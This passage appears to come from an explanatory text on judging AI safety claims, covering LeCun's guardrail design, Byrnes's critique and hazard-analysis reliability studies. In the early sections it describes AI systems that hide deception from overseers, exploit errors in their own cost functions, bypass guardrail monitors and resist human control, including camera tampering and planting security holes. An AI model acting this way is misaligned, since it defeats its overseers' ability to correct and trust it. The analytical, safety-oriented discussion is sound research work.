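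Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, applied the same kind of scrutiny to many designs at once. He asks four questions about each:

- **Outer alignment:** if the AI really pursued the objective used in training, would people like the result?
- **Inner alignment:** will training produce an AI that pursues that objective?
- **Training competitiveness:** could a team that is ahead of its rivals afford this training without losing its lead?
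- **Performance competitiveness:** could the finished AI do the jobs people want advanced AI for?

The last two are included because doing nothing would be very safe but wouldn't help anyone. Here are four of the designs, each with one of the problems he raises.

| Design | Idea | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Two copies of a model argue in front of a human judge | Some true answers are harder to defend than false ones, so the truth loses |
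| Approval-based amplification | A model learns to give answers that a human, helped by another copy of the model, approves of | The model learns to give convincing but bad answers |
| Microscope AI | People study what a predictive model has learned and make the decisions themselves | The model has to search for good actions in order to answer some questions, so it isn't a pure predictor |
| STEM AI | A model works only on science, engineering and mathematics and never thinks about people | The model creates other models that do |

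Two of the proposals differ mainly in when an overseer checks the model for deception. If the overseer checks only now and then, the model could become deceptive between checks and learn to hide it. The other proposal trains the model on the overseer's verdict throughout, which might prevent deception from starting, but the model may then learn to pass the check while still being deceptive. Each fix therefore has to be examined for ways it could fail, as do the remedies in a failure-mode table.

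Hubinger mostly concludes that a design would work under certain conditions. He considers it a very open question whether honest arguments win in debate. He also warns that each proposal's inventors might not endorse the version he chose. This matters for any failure story, because a critic can refute a version that nobody is defending.

### LeCun's claim

The computer scientist Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when he set out a design for human-like machine intelligence. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes a system that chooses actions by planning. A perception module estimates the state of the world. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions, a world model predicts the states that would follow, and a cost module gives each predicted state s a number, its "energy":

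C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s), where IC(s) = u₁·IC₁(s) + … + u_k·IC_k(s)

The actor searches for the sequence with the lowest total energy, carries out the first action or two, and starts again.

IC is the intrinsic cost, whose terms are built-in drives such as avoiding damage, keeping the battery charged, seeking new situations and finding human pain unpleasant. TC is the critic, a learned component that predicts future intrinsic cost so that the system doesn't have to run its world model far ahead. It learns by comparing its predictions with the intrinsic cost the system later records.

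The safety claim rests on the intrinsic cost. LeCun wants it to be immutable, so that the system can't drift towards bad behaviour. Two years later, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, put the claim more strongly. He described systems that are controllable and safe "By design, not by fine-tuning", with fixed "guardrail objectives" that can make them "safe by construction". Written out like the truck's claim, this comes to something like:

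> The system will not cause harm, whatever its world model has learned, as long as the guardrail terms measure harm correctly, the system predicts the consequences of its actions well enough, no other cost outweighs the guardrails, and every action goes through the planner.

The 2022 design doesn't guarantee the last two conditions. Suppose the yard truck used LeCun's planner, and a person was standing beside the lane. Each second of waiting adds 1 unit to a plan's penalty, and squeezing past the person adds 15 units times the guardrail's weight. With a weight of 1, the truck waits if the delay is at most 15 seconds and otherwise squeezes past. Doubling the weight only raises that threshold to 30 seconds. A hard limit that rejects every plan with too small a gap would solve this, but in a weighted sum a large enough benefit can outweigh any finite penalty. Another module, the configurator,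 which LeCun calls the most mysterious part of the proposal, sets the weights u₁ to u_k. If it can set a guardrail's weight to zero, the guardrail has no effect, even though the guardrail itself is immutable.

The design also has a fast mode, in which a learned policy turns perceptions directly into actions without using the cost module. The policy can learn from the planner's choices, so it will often act as the planner would have, but no guardrail checks its actions. In the terms used for the truck, the fast mode is a path around the monitor. A designer could close this path by running each fast action through the world model first, though that would make the mode somewhat slower.

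### Byrnes's objection

Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, challenges the condition that the built-in costs measure the right thing. He considers an AI capable of human-level scientific research.

**Some of the built-in drives work against human control.** If the system is built to avoid a low battery and predicts that people might not recharge it, it will favor plans that let it recharge without asking permission. Pain avoidance and curiosity can also lead it to avoid human control. Designers could remove these three drives, but Byrnes thinks the system may need curiosity to learn at all. Useful goals such as designing a better solar cell create the same pressure, because nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interference.

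**Friendly drives would have to outweigh these.** LeCun lists some, such as empathy. People have both kind and selfish drives, and the kind ones don't always outweigh the selfish ones.

**Nobody knows how to write the friendly drives.** LeCun describes them in a few phrases, so Byrnes guesses at an implementation. People watch video from the robot and score each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with humans, whether nearby humans are feeling joy, whether the robot is in human company, whether a human is praising it, and whether a human is in pain. A neural network learns to predict a weighted average of the scores, with a negative weight on pain. The designers then freeze the network and put it into the intrinsic cost.

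Suppose the AI straps people into beds and gives them endless heroin, and they keep thanking it in their delirium. The network could give this scene the highest score on the first four questions and the lowest for pain, the best possible combination.

**The planner tends to find errors in its own cost function.** The frozen network and the critic will both make errors, because the network has to judge scenes unlike any that people scored and the critic has to judge plans unlike any the system has tried. If the errors were random, most might do little harm, but the planner searches for the lowest cost, which can lead it to plans whose cost is low by mistake. Stress-testing algorithms search for failures in a similar way, but the planner is part of the product and carries out the plans it finds.

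Byrnes concludes that the AI would end up with strange motives that its designers could not predict. He considers a penalty for unfamiliar plans, but thinks the obvious versions would also stop the AI from inventing anything.

### Replies

A commenter pointed out that the intrinsic cost reads the AI's internal representation of the world, not raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might help the frozen network generalise, but people would then have to label internal states that they may not understand. The representation also changes as the AI learns, so a frozen cost function could end up responding to something different. Another commenter suggested training separate networks to translate the internal states into text, and slowing the world model's learning so that people could keep up. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), a separate post, proposes changes to LeCun's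 architecture to address the problems Byrnes raised, and if the design needs those changes to be safe, the original was not safe by construction.

Byrnes anticipates another objection, that LeCun wrote a vision paper in which every part is sketchy. He compares the project to engineering a new intelligent species, where working out how to make it care about people should come first.

In later statements, LeCun restated the claim and said a little about how to fulfil it. In his 2024 lecture, he proposed solving alignment through trial and error in sandboxed systems. He added that people already have experience designing objectives for humans and "superhuman entities", and that "It's called law making." He also listed as unsolved the problem of how to prevent bad plans where the world model is unreliable, which directly affects the guardrails.

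Trial and error is a reasonable way to handle failures that show up in a sandbox and do little damage there. It is also compatible with immutable guardrails, since developers can change them between versions. The comparison with law is less reassuring, because legislators write vague laws and rely on courts to interpret them, while a planner minimises exactly the function it is given.

In an August 2025 LinkedIn post covered by The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, LeCun named two essential guardrails, empathy and submission to humans. He also wanted many simple rules, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife.

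Byrnes's objection is much weaker against the simple rules. Engineers can express "don't run people over" as a minimum gap, much like the truck's formula, and then argue about sensors and brakes. Nobody has a comparable formula for empathy, and LeCun's post doesn't provide one.

LeCun still proposes this design. *World Models* (LeCun, 2026) cites the 2022 paper as his long-term vision and again relies on guardrail objectives to implement safety constraints. His company, AMI Labs, promises systems that are "controllable and safe", and Brown University (2026) reports that the company has raised over $1 billion.

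### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues made a different claim of safety by design in 2025. They want to avoid building an agent, whereas LeCun wants to give one the right goals. Their proposed Scientist AI would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to explain data, another would answer questions using those theories, and both would track the uncertainty in their results. People could use it for research, or as a guardrail that estimates whether another AI's proposed action would cause harm.

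The main objection is that the questions a model is asked can reintroduce agency. Hubinger raised this objection in 2020 against microscope AI, which is also meant to be a pure predictor. To answer "what is the best action for agent A to take in state x", a model probably has to run some kind of search for good actions.

Even a passive predictor can become part of an agent. Suppose a program asks the predictor what would happen after each of 1,000 possible commands, carries out the one with the best predicted result, and repeats this every second. The predictor has no goals, but the combination is a planner with a world model, which is what LeCun proposed. This example refutes the claim that whatever people build from a safe predictor will also be safe, but not the narrower claim that the predictor is safe when it only answers questions.

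Byrnes's problem would also apply to Scientist AI used as a guardrail. An agent that searches widely for permitted actions will tend to find some whose harm the guardrail underestimates. Tracking uncertainty should help, because the guardrail could block any action whose harm is uncertain, but it would then also block many harmless new ideas.

### The form of the argument

These failure stories share a structure:

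1. A system built to the design selects actions by a certain rule.
2. A certain situation could arise.
3. In that situation, the rule selects a certain action.
4. The action causes serious harm.
5. Therefore, a system built to the design can cause serious harm.

If the first four statements are true, the fifth follows. Like a stress case, the argument refutes "this design cannot fail" but doesn't show how likely failure is.

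Premise 1 is weak when the design is vague. Byrnes acknowledges that he had to guess how LeCun would implement empathy. LeCun could answer that he meant something else, and the heroin story would then refute only Byrnes's version. But LeCun would still have to say what he did mean, because a design too vague to refute is also too vague to justify calling it "safe by construction".

Premise 2 fails if the story contradicts itself, as in the example of the computer that had to simulate itself, or if it requires abilities the system won't have. For example, a truck that can only steer and brake can't set up heroin drips. Byrnes's story is about an AI that can invent new technology, so it may not apply to a system that controls an industrial process, which is one of the uses AMI Labs has in mind.

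The heroin story is weakest at premise 3. Byrnes notes that a high score for the scene doesn't immediately mean the AI would try to bring it about. The planner would have to come up with the plan, and the critic would have to rate it well despite never having seen anything like it. He thinks some failure of this general kind is fairly likely, but the story doesn't establish that.

Premise 4 is easy to accept here. It is harder in milder stories, such as one in which an AI recharges itself without asking.

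Byrnes also objects that LeCun has given no detailed argument that the built-in costs would produce a controllable AI. This objection doesn't depend on the story, and it seems right, which is enough to leave LeCun's safety claim unsupported. But Byrnes's prediction that the AI would try to escape human control needs more evidence than a coherent story.

### Detailed stories feel more probable than they are

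Adding a detail to a story can never make it more probable, because the new detail must be true as well as everything already in the story. People often feel that the more detailed story is more probable, a mistake that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the conjunction fallacy.

If each of the four steps in Christiano's camera story has a 70% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the whole story has a probability of 0.7⁴, or about 24%. He also suggests two details, that the AI plants security holes in some configuration files and that it recruits an outside attacker with an innocent-looking email. If each detail has a 20% chance, adding both lowers the probability to about 1%, although many readers will find the detailed version more convincing.

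It would also be a mistake to dismiss the danger because the detailed version is so unlikely, since the AI could tamper with the cameras in some other way. The general story still has a probability of 24%, and even that would only be a lower limit on the risk, because a design can also fail in entirely different ways. Details are useful for checking whether a story is possible, but anyone estimating its probability should leave them out.

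All these percentages are invented, and there is little to base better ones on for a design that exists only on paper. ARC, the research organisation Christiano founded, is working on estimates for existing models. One of its researchers describes the hope of calculating the probability of catastrophic failure from the structure a model acquires in training, without waiting for an example of the failure.

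### When nobody can find a failure story

A design that passes a search for failure stories gains some credibility, but how much depends on how good the search was. Suppose that 30% of proposed designs are safe, and that reviewers never find a plausible failure story for a safe one. If they find one for 80% of the unsafe designs, a design that passes has a 68% chance of being safe. If they find one for only 20% of the unsafe designs, passing raises the chance from 30% to 35%.

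The search may be weak because reviewers stop after a few weeks or share the designer's assumptions. They also have to anticipate the plans of a system that may be better at planning than they are. In the camera story, the raters watch a prediction of the harmful plan and still don't recognise it. Proposals that rest on proof are meant to avoid relying on the reviewers' imagination by covering every case within a mathematical model of the system.

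## Do walkthroughs find the failures that happen?

Nobody knows what share of unsafe AI system designs reviewers would catch before the systems are built, but researchers have tried to measure how well walkthroughs work for a chemical plant, two hospitals and several transport systems.

These studies examine repeatability, which is how closely two teams' findings agree when they analyse the same system, and criterion validity, which is how closely those findings match what actually happens.

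A repeatable analysis can still miss failures. If two teams analyse the yard truck separately, and both list the frozen scanner but not rain, their work is perfectly repeatable, but the truck still hits a trailer on the first wet day. Poor repeatability, however, always means that something is wrong. If the teams' estimates of how often the scanner freezes differ by a factor of 1,000, at least one of them is off by a factor of 30 or more.

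### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

Between 1998 and 2001, seven European teams analysed the same ammonia store in a project called ASSURANCE. The plant had a 15,000-tonne refrigerated tank, ten smaller pressurised tanks, pipelines, and arms for unloading ships and trucks. Every team received the same documents and could question the staff, but there was only one site visit. The teams used their own methods, which included HAZOP, checklists and diagrams similar to fault trees.

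Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) found in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* that the teams' lists of hazardous events differed substantially in detail, but every team identified the most important ones. This is encouraging, but there was no accident to compare the lists with, so the analysts themselves decided which events were important.

Six of the teams then estimated how often a set of specified accidents would happen. Some of their estimates differed widely. One team estimated that a certain ten-inch pipe would break about once in 2,500 years, and another estimated once in 50 million years. The project later gave the teams shared assumptions about the plant and had them calculate again.

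| Event | First estimates (per year) | Highest ÷ lowest | With shared assumptions (per year) | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-inch pipe breaks | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ to 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 20,000 | 8.0 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 6 |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.8 × 10⁻³ | 1,400 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ to 8.0 × 10⁻³ | 600 |
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.7 × 10⁻³ | 25,000 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.1 × 10⁻³ | 14,000 |
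| Truck's tank bursts | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ to 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 150 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 3,100 |

Most of the disagreement about the pipe came from different assumptions about its length and hours of use, rather than about how often pipes break. The teams assumed lengths from 10 m to 900 m. The lowest estimate is roughly right for 100 m of pipe used for 20 hours a year, if each metre has a 1 in 10 million chance of breaking in a year of continuous use. The team with the highest estimate assumed only 10 m of pipe but included damage from outside, which accounted for most of its figure. Once all the teams assumed 10 m of pipe used for 8,000 hours a year, their estimates were within a factor of six of each other. In an ordinary project, the analysts could have asked the plant's staff for these facts, so the first set of figures makes the method look worse than it is.

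Shared facts didn't help the teams agree on the truck's unloading arm. One team had split the accident into four causes, such as the truck driving off too early, but had failure records for only one. It guessed figures for the other three, and those guesses made up most of its total. Excluding this team, the highest estimate is 40 times the lowest. For the truck's tank, the range of estimates widened because one team's figure rose about 600-fold.

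Lauridsen and colleagues report good agreement on the ranking of the accidents. Four of the six teams rated the ship's unloading arm as the most likely to fail, and the paper says all six put the bursting truck tank last, although one team's printed figure for the ten-inch pipe is lower still. Large errors in the estimates can leave the ranking unchanged because a pessimistic analyst tends to overestimate everything. The teams agreed mainly on the most and least likely accidents, though, and even there one team's figures put the ship's arm seventh out of eleven.

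The seventh team counted how many independent things would have to go wrong before each accident could happen, instead of estimating probabilities. By this count, the bursting truck tank was among the most likely accidents and the failure of the ship's arm among the least likely, which is almost the reverse of the other teams' ranking. Lauridsen and colleagues blame the method, which counts barriers but ignores how strong they are. On the yard truck, a monitor that fails every second time would count as much as one that fails once in a million. The same problem affects any safety claim based on how many mechanisms or layers a system has.

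The teams also disagreed about how far the damage would reach. If a pressurised tank burst in unfavourable weather, one team estimated that the gas could kill at least 1% of people within 570 m, while another put the distance at 3,800 m. Town planning maps based on these estimates could have differed greatly.

Some of this arose because teams interpreted the same words differently. For the refrigerated tank, some teams took "catastrophic rupture" to mean that the whole tank vanishes and releases its contents at once. Others assumed that the inner tank breaks but the concrete wall around it holds, and one team assumed that 40% of the roof breaks. A six-part scenario with a precise stimulus would have prevented these differences in interpretation.

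### What two hospital teams missed

Hospitals record what goes wrong, so researchers can compare a walkthrough with real incidents. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) did this in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* for two teams from English teaching hospitals. In 2009, each team had carried out an FMEA on the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin, from prescribing to patient monitoring.

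The hospitals' incident database contained 22 relevant reports from the previous three years. Thirteen (59%) were of types the teams had listed. Of the nine the teams had missed, seven were omitted doses and two were prescriptions for the wrong route (the way a drug enters the body).

A missed dose is an easy failure to imagine. The HAZOP guide word *no* would have led the teams to it, as would the first question in STPA, what happens if someone doesn't give a command. This is easy to say in hindsight, but it is a good argument for working through a fixed list of prompts. The teams could also have checked the database, since the incidents had already happened. Shebl and colleagues recommend that teams use such records as well as their own experience.

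The 59% is rough because it comes from only 22 incidents, so chance alone would allow a true value anywhere from about 39% to 77%. The database is also very incomplete. Shebl and colleagues cite a comparison in which reporting systems picked up only about 6% of the harmful events that researchers found by reviewing patients' records. If staff are more likely to report some kinds of error than others, the teams' true hit rate could be higher or lower.

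The teams' probability scores matched the database poorly. The teams expected most of the failures to happen at least once a month, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. The teams may still have been right, because a failure that is common on the wards can look rare in the database if most cases go unreported. If a failure happens every month for three years and staff report 6% of cases, the database will contain about two reports of it.

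Shebl and colleagues also asked 56 other staff members to comment on the finished FMEA. Only three did, all of them senior doctors, and one pointed out important omissions, such as checking for allergies. Three replies are too few to measure anything, but asking for comments took almost no effort and produced new failure modes, so the step is worth copying.

Researchers still rarely check whether an FMEA prevents harm. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, Färlin‐Helin, Narsakka and colleagues (2026) had staff at a Finnish children's hospital examine eight processes. The teams listed 59 failure modes and planned 52 remedies, and the researchers concluded that the method was suitable. But they judged it by how well the teams could use it, not by whether incidents decreased. They note that FMEA studies seldom report a reduction in failures.

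### Which method finds more?

Advocates of STPA argue that it finds hazards that older methods miss. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, tested this with 21 students in three groups of seven. Each group used fault trees, FMEA and STPA once, each time on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision-warning system. The students had two hours per session to write a list of safety requirements for the software. The researchers scored each method by its recall:

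recall = requirements found with this method / requirements found with all three methods

| Method | Average recall | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| STPA | 0.44 | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 0.33 | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 0.23 | 88 minutes |

"Recall" usually means the share of the right answers that someone found. Here nobody knew the right answers, so the researchers divided by the total number the students had listed. If three teams list 9, 7 and 4 dangers for the yard truck, with no overlap, the first team's recall is 9/20, or 0.45. Its score would be the same even if the truck had 100 dangers and the team had found only 9% of them.

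The three averages add up to 1.00, which is odd. If the researchers had counted each distinct requirement once, every requirement that two methods found would have pushed the sum above 1. Either the methods never found the same requirement, which is hard to believe, or the total counts duplicates separately. In both cases, the score is each method's share of all the requirements listed, and a group could raise it by listing more requirements.

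STPA produced the longest lists, and the extra time doesn't fully explain this, since the students using STPA also wrote about 10% more requirements per minute than those using FMEA. But each average is based on only three lists, written by people with little experience of safety analysis. The task also suited STPA, because every unsafe control action can be turned into a requirement, while a fault tree is meant to explain how one particular accident could happen.

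Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, found much less difference. One of the researchers analysed a car's collision-avoidance system with STPA and found 22 hazards. Another analysed it with FMEA, without having looked at the first analyst's results, and found 21. Some entries described the same hazard, so there were 30 distinct hazards in total. Both methods found 11 of these, only STPA found another 11, and only FMEA found the remaining 8. (A diagram in the paper gives 13 shared hazards because two of the STPA hazards each correspond to two FMEA entries.)

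Each list omitted things that it should have shared with the other. Only the STPA list included the car braking on a false signal. Only the FMEA list included a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking, which tied for the highest risk priority number in the FMEA. The hazards that only FMEA found all concerned software, components or the system as a whole, whereas two of those that only STPA found involved interaction between components. This fits the claim that STPA is better at finding interactions, but two hazards are very weak evidence for it. Each method also had only one analyst, so the study can't show whether the methods or the people made the difference.

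Overlap between two lists can be used to estimate what both of them missed. Biologists count fish in a similar way: they catch some, mark them and put them back, and then see what share of a second catch is marked. In this case, the FMEA analyst found 11 of the 22 hazards on the STPA list, or half. If FMEA finds half of all hazards, the 19 distinct hazards on its list imply a total of

22 × 19 / 11 = 38

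The two analysts found 30 hazards between them, which leaves about eight that neither found. The true number is probably higher, because the calculation assumes that all hazards are equally easy to find. Both analysts will find the obvious ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small.

### Comparisons that start from a known accident

Testing criterion validity requires a real failure that the researchers know about but the analysts don't. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes such a test, which Jamal and colleagues published in 2022. An experienced team had done a HAZOP on part of a fertiliser plant before it opened and recommended 436 actions. None of them was to close a particular gas supply valve when one of the reactors tripped, and this omission contributed to a hydrogen fire. A second expert team, which knew nothing about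 the fire, later analysed the same design with STPA.

The HAZOP result is strong evidence against completeness, since a qualified team with a very long list still missed a cause of a real fire. It is much weaker evidence about which method is better. The researchers chose a plant where HAZOP was already known to have missed something, so on that point STPA could only match HAZOP or beat it. A fair comparison would also need plants where HAZOP had caught the problem, to see whether STPA would have caught it too. Leveson, who invented STPA, considers this the most scientific comparison of the two methods.

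The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission held a series of workshops to find out whether its staff could learn STPA. Thomas, Birla and colleagues (2021) report in *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* that participants used it to find real design flaws that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. This evidence has the same weakness as the fertiliser study, because it counts what the older methods missed but not what they found. The staff were cautious about relying on STPA, noting that an analysis depends on the analysts' competence and that the agency lacked specific enough criteria for judging either the analysts or their results.

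The Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for power companies, compared several of these methods for digital control systems in nuclear plants. It concluded that no single method could deal with all the hazards. Sandia National Laboratories then developed a procedure that combines STPA with fault trees.

Nuclear researchers have run a better kind of test on a related method, human reliability analysis, which predicts how often operators will make mistakes. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* describes two large studies that compared analysts' predictions with what real crews did during simulated accidents. Simulators let researchers observe as many accidents as they like without waiting for one or choosing a plant that has already had one. In the American study, some methods were each tried by two teams, which makes it easier to separate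 the method's effect from the team's.

Taylor writes in *Improving Scenario Analysis for HRA* that the predicted error rates varied partly because some methods were weak at working out how the scenario would unfold. Most methods require analysts to do this before calculating anything, but don't specify how or in how much depth. Analysts who picture different events will calculate different numbers, as the ammonia teams did with their "catastrophic rupture".

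AI companies could run similar tests on their own systems. Mylius suggests that a company assign one or two people to apply STPA to a single threat, then compare their findings with the hazards its current techniques have identified. That would measure how much the two lists overlap. To measure criterion validity, the company would also have to keep both lists unchanged and check them against later incidents, including those that only a simulated deployment reveals.

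### Language models as hazard analysts

Language models can write a hazard list in minutes, but they did poorly on their own in the first tests. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and FRAM without human help. ChatGPT generally did better, but neither model analysed the system as a whole or followed up on its own earlier answers. The second fault is serious in STPA, where each step uses the results of the one before. The models are now old, so the finding is weak evidence of what current ones can do.

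*SAFARI* (2026) tests several newer models on real analyses from industry. The models have to describe hazardous events and rate how severe they are, how often people are exposed to them and how easily a driver could control them. They also set safety goals and estimate how long the system has to react to a fault. This is a much broader test than the earlier work, which was mostly case studies.

If the answer key for such a benchmark is an analysis by human experts, even a perfect score would not show whether the model finds the failures that happen. A model would lose no marks for repeating the experts' omissions, and it might be marked wrong for finding a hazard they had missed. The problem is worse for frequencies, because a model trained to match one of the ammonia teams could be off by a factor of thousands by another team's estimates.

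*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) explores having a language model validate its own hazard analysis. Such a check can catch contradictions and skipped steps. It is less likely to catch something like the omitted doses, because a model that missed them the first time may well miss them again. The fish calculation would then be misleading, since two runs of the same model could produce nearly identical lists, which would suggest that almost nothing was missing.

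A more promising use is to have a model add to a list people have already written, because useful suggestions are valuable even if someone has to sort them from many useless ones.

### Using the results for the yard truck

In the yard truck's fault tree, a frozen scanner causes about 100 times as many collisions as independent failures of the planner and the monitor. Even if that ratio is wrong by a factor of ten, the scanner still ranks first, so the team can use the analysis to decide what to fix.

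Suppose the yard's operator will accept one collision in 50,000 approaches. The estimated rate, about 1 in 100,000, is half that, but the team can't claim to have met the limit. The ammonia teams' estimates often differed by a factor of ten or more even after the teams had agreed on the facts about the plant, and if the truck's estimate were too low by that much, its true collision rate would be far over the limit. To support the claim, the team would need to measure how often the scanner freezes.

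The team also can't claim that its list is complete, however long it is. It can have a second team analyse the truck independently, look through the yard's accident records, and ask the forklift drivers what is missing. Each of these will probably add hazards to the list. The hazards already listed are real even if others are missing, so the team can start fixing them straight away.

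## What follows when a system passes its cases

Suppose the yard truck's team fixes every hazard on its list, runs 3,000 tests and sees no collision. The team would like to conclude that the truck is safe. That takes four premises:

1. There were enough cases.
2. The cases matched the operational profile, meaning that each kind of situation came up about as often as it does in real use.
3. Someone would have noticed any failure.
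4. The system in use is the system that passed.

If all four hold, the team can conclude that the truck fails less than once in a given number of runs, but not that it never fails, because a truck with a low enough failure rate could still pass any number of runs.

### How many passes are enough

Suppose the truck fails in a fraction p of its runs, and the runs are independent, so that the result of one tells you nothing about the next. The chance that n runs all pass is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

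(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 clean runs, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000. A truck that fails more often than that would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 3,000. The probability that the truck is good enough also depends on how good it was likely to be before testing, so it need not be 95%.

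A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, or 1 in 630 for 3,000 runs. To get back to 1 in 1,000, the team would need about 4,740 runs in total without a second failure. It couldn't repair the truck during those runs, because the earlier ones would not have tested the repaired truck.

The same rule works for time. After T hours without a failure, the upper limit is 3/T failures per hour. A claim that the truck injures someone less than once in 10 million operating hours therefore needs 30 million hours without an injury, which would take a fleet of 100 trucks 34 years of working day and night. For the most critical systems, such as flight controls, engineers often aim for 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. Showing that a system meets this target takes 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one copy or about 340 years for a thousand copies running in parallel.

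The best-known calculation of this kind concerns driverless cars. About one person dies for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are at least that safe, according to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016). The 3/n rule gives the same figure for a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving around the clock at an average of 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

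*Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, found that some comparisons would take hundreds of billions of miles, and concluded that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars go on sale. Fleets have grown since then, but a company that collects its miles by carrying passengers has already released its system.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes a mailing list message from the software reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who considers the RAND conclusion right for anyone whose only evidence is how far the cars have driven without an accident.

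Much earlier, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) had made the general case in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They argued that the requirements for the most critical software are often near or beyond the limit of what developers can achieve, and more often beyond what they can demonstrate. Software may meet such requirements even if nobody can show it by testing.

Suppose that all failure rates seemed equally plausible beforehand. After t hours without a failure, the plausibility of a rate λ is proportional to e^(−λt). The chance of a further s hours without a failure is e^(−λs), and averaging this over the remaining plausible rates gives

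chance of s more clean hours = t/(t + s)

A year without a failure therefore gives a 50% chance that the next year will also be failure-free. To be 99% sure that the next year will be failure-free, you would need 99 years without a failure.

IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level but notes that extremely high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out.

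In a safety architecture, a team can multiply the failure limits of the planner and the monitor only if the two fail independently. If the team tests them separately, with 3,000 clean runs each, each limit is 1 in 1,000, and multiplying them gives one in a million. But a frozen scanner disables both. Demonstrating one in a million by testing them together would take 3 million runs, and the separate tests can't replace those runs unless the team can establish independence in some other way, such as by inspecting the design.

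### Counting evidence from before the tests

Developers usually know something about a system before they test it, perhaps from a proof of part of the design or years of experience with a similar product. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge as a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates before testing. But nobody can justify a probability for every possible rate.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, start from an expert's simple claim and the expert's doubt about it. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs and uses the most pessimistic prior that fits them. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies this method to driverless cars.

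For the truck, suppose the assessor has confidence θ that the failure rate is at most ε, and wants to show that it is at most some higher limit b. The most pessimistic prior assumes that a good truck fails at exactly the rate ε, which makes its clean record as unlikely as the assessor's belief permits. It also assumes that a bad truck is only just worse than b, which makes a clean record as easy as possible for it. After n clean runs, the confidence that the rate is at most b is at least

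θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

When ε is 1 in 10,000 and b is 1 in 1,000, the number of clean runs needed for 95% confidence depends heavily on θ.

| Confidence before testing that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

With even odds beforehand, the method requires slightly more runs than the 3/n rule. With 90% confidence beforehand, it requires about a quarter as many as the rule. The same calculation reduces the 275 million miles to about 76 million for an assessor who is already 90% sure that the cars cause at most a tenth as many deaths as human drivers. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that fairly high confidence beforehand could reduce the testing to a feasible amount.

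The danger, as the last row of the table shows, is that an assessor who starts at 95% doesn't need to test anything. The result is then only as good as the reasons for the starting figure. Some of the estimates from the seven teams at the ammonia plant differed by a factor of thousands. If "90% sure" comes from that sort of judgement, the 830 runs are a poor substitute for 3,000.

### Cases that match real use

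The 3/n rule limits the failure rate only for the mix of cases tested. If the testers ran 3,000 stops, all on dry ground, the limit of 1 in 1,000 applies only to dry stops. If 1 stop in 20 in actual use is on a wet surface, the overall failure rate could be as high as 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 1, or about 5.1%. Another million dry stops would lower this only to about 5%.

Hand-picked cases therefore give no rate. If a team passes all 200 cases on its list, the pass rate is a fact about the list, and a different team could have written a list with a pass rate of 60% for the same truck. (Importance sampling can correct for a deliberately unrealistic mixture, but only if the testers know how often each case arises in real use.)

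A team might reply that its cases are harder than ordinary work, so the truck must do even better in the yard. This can be a good argument when the cases and the work differ only in ways the team understands. A truck that can stop with a full load on a downhill slope can presumably also stop when it is empty on level ground. But the argument doesn't cover difficulties the team didn't test, such as rain if it tested only loads and slopes.

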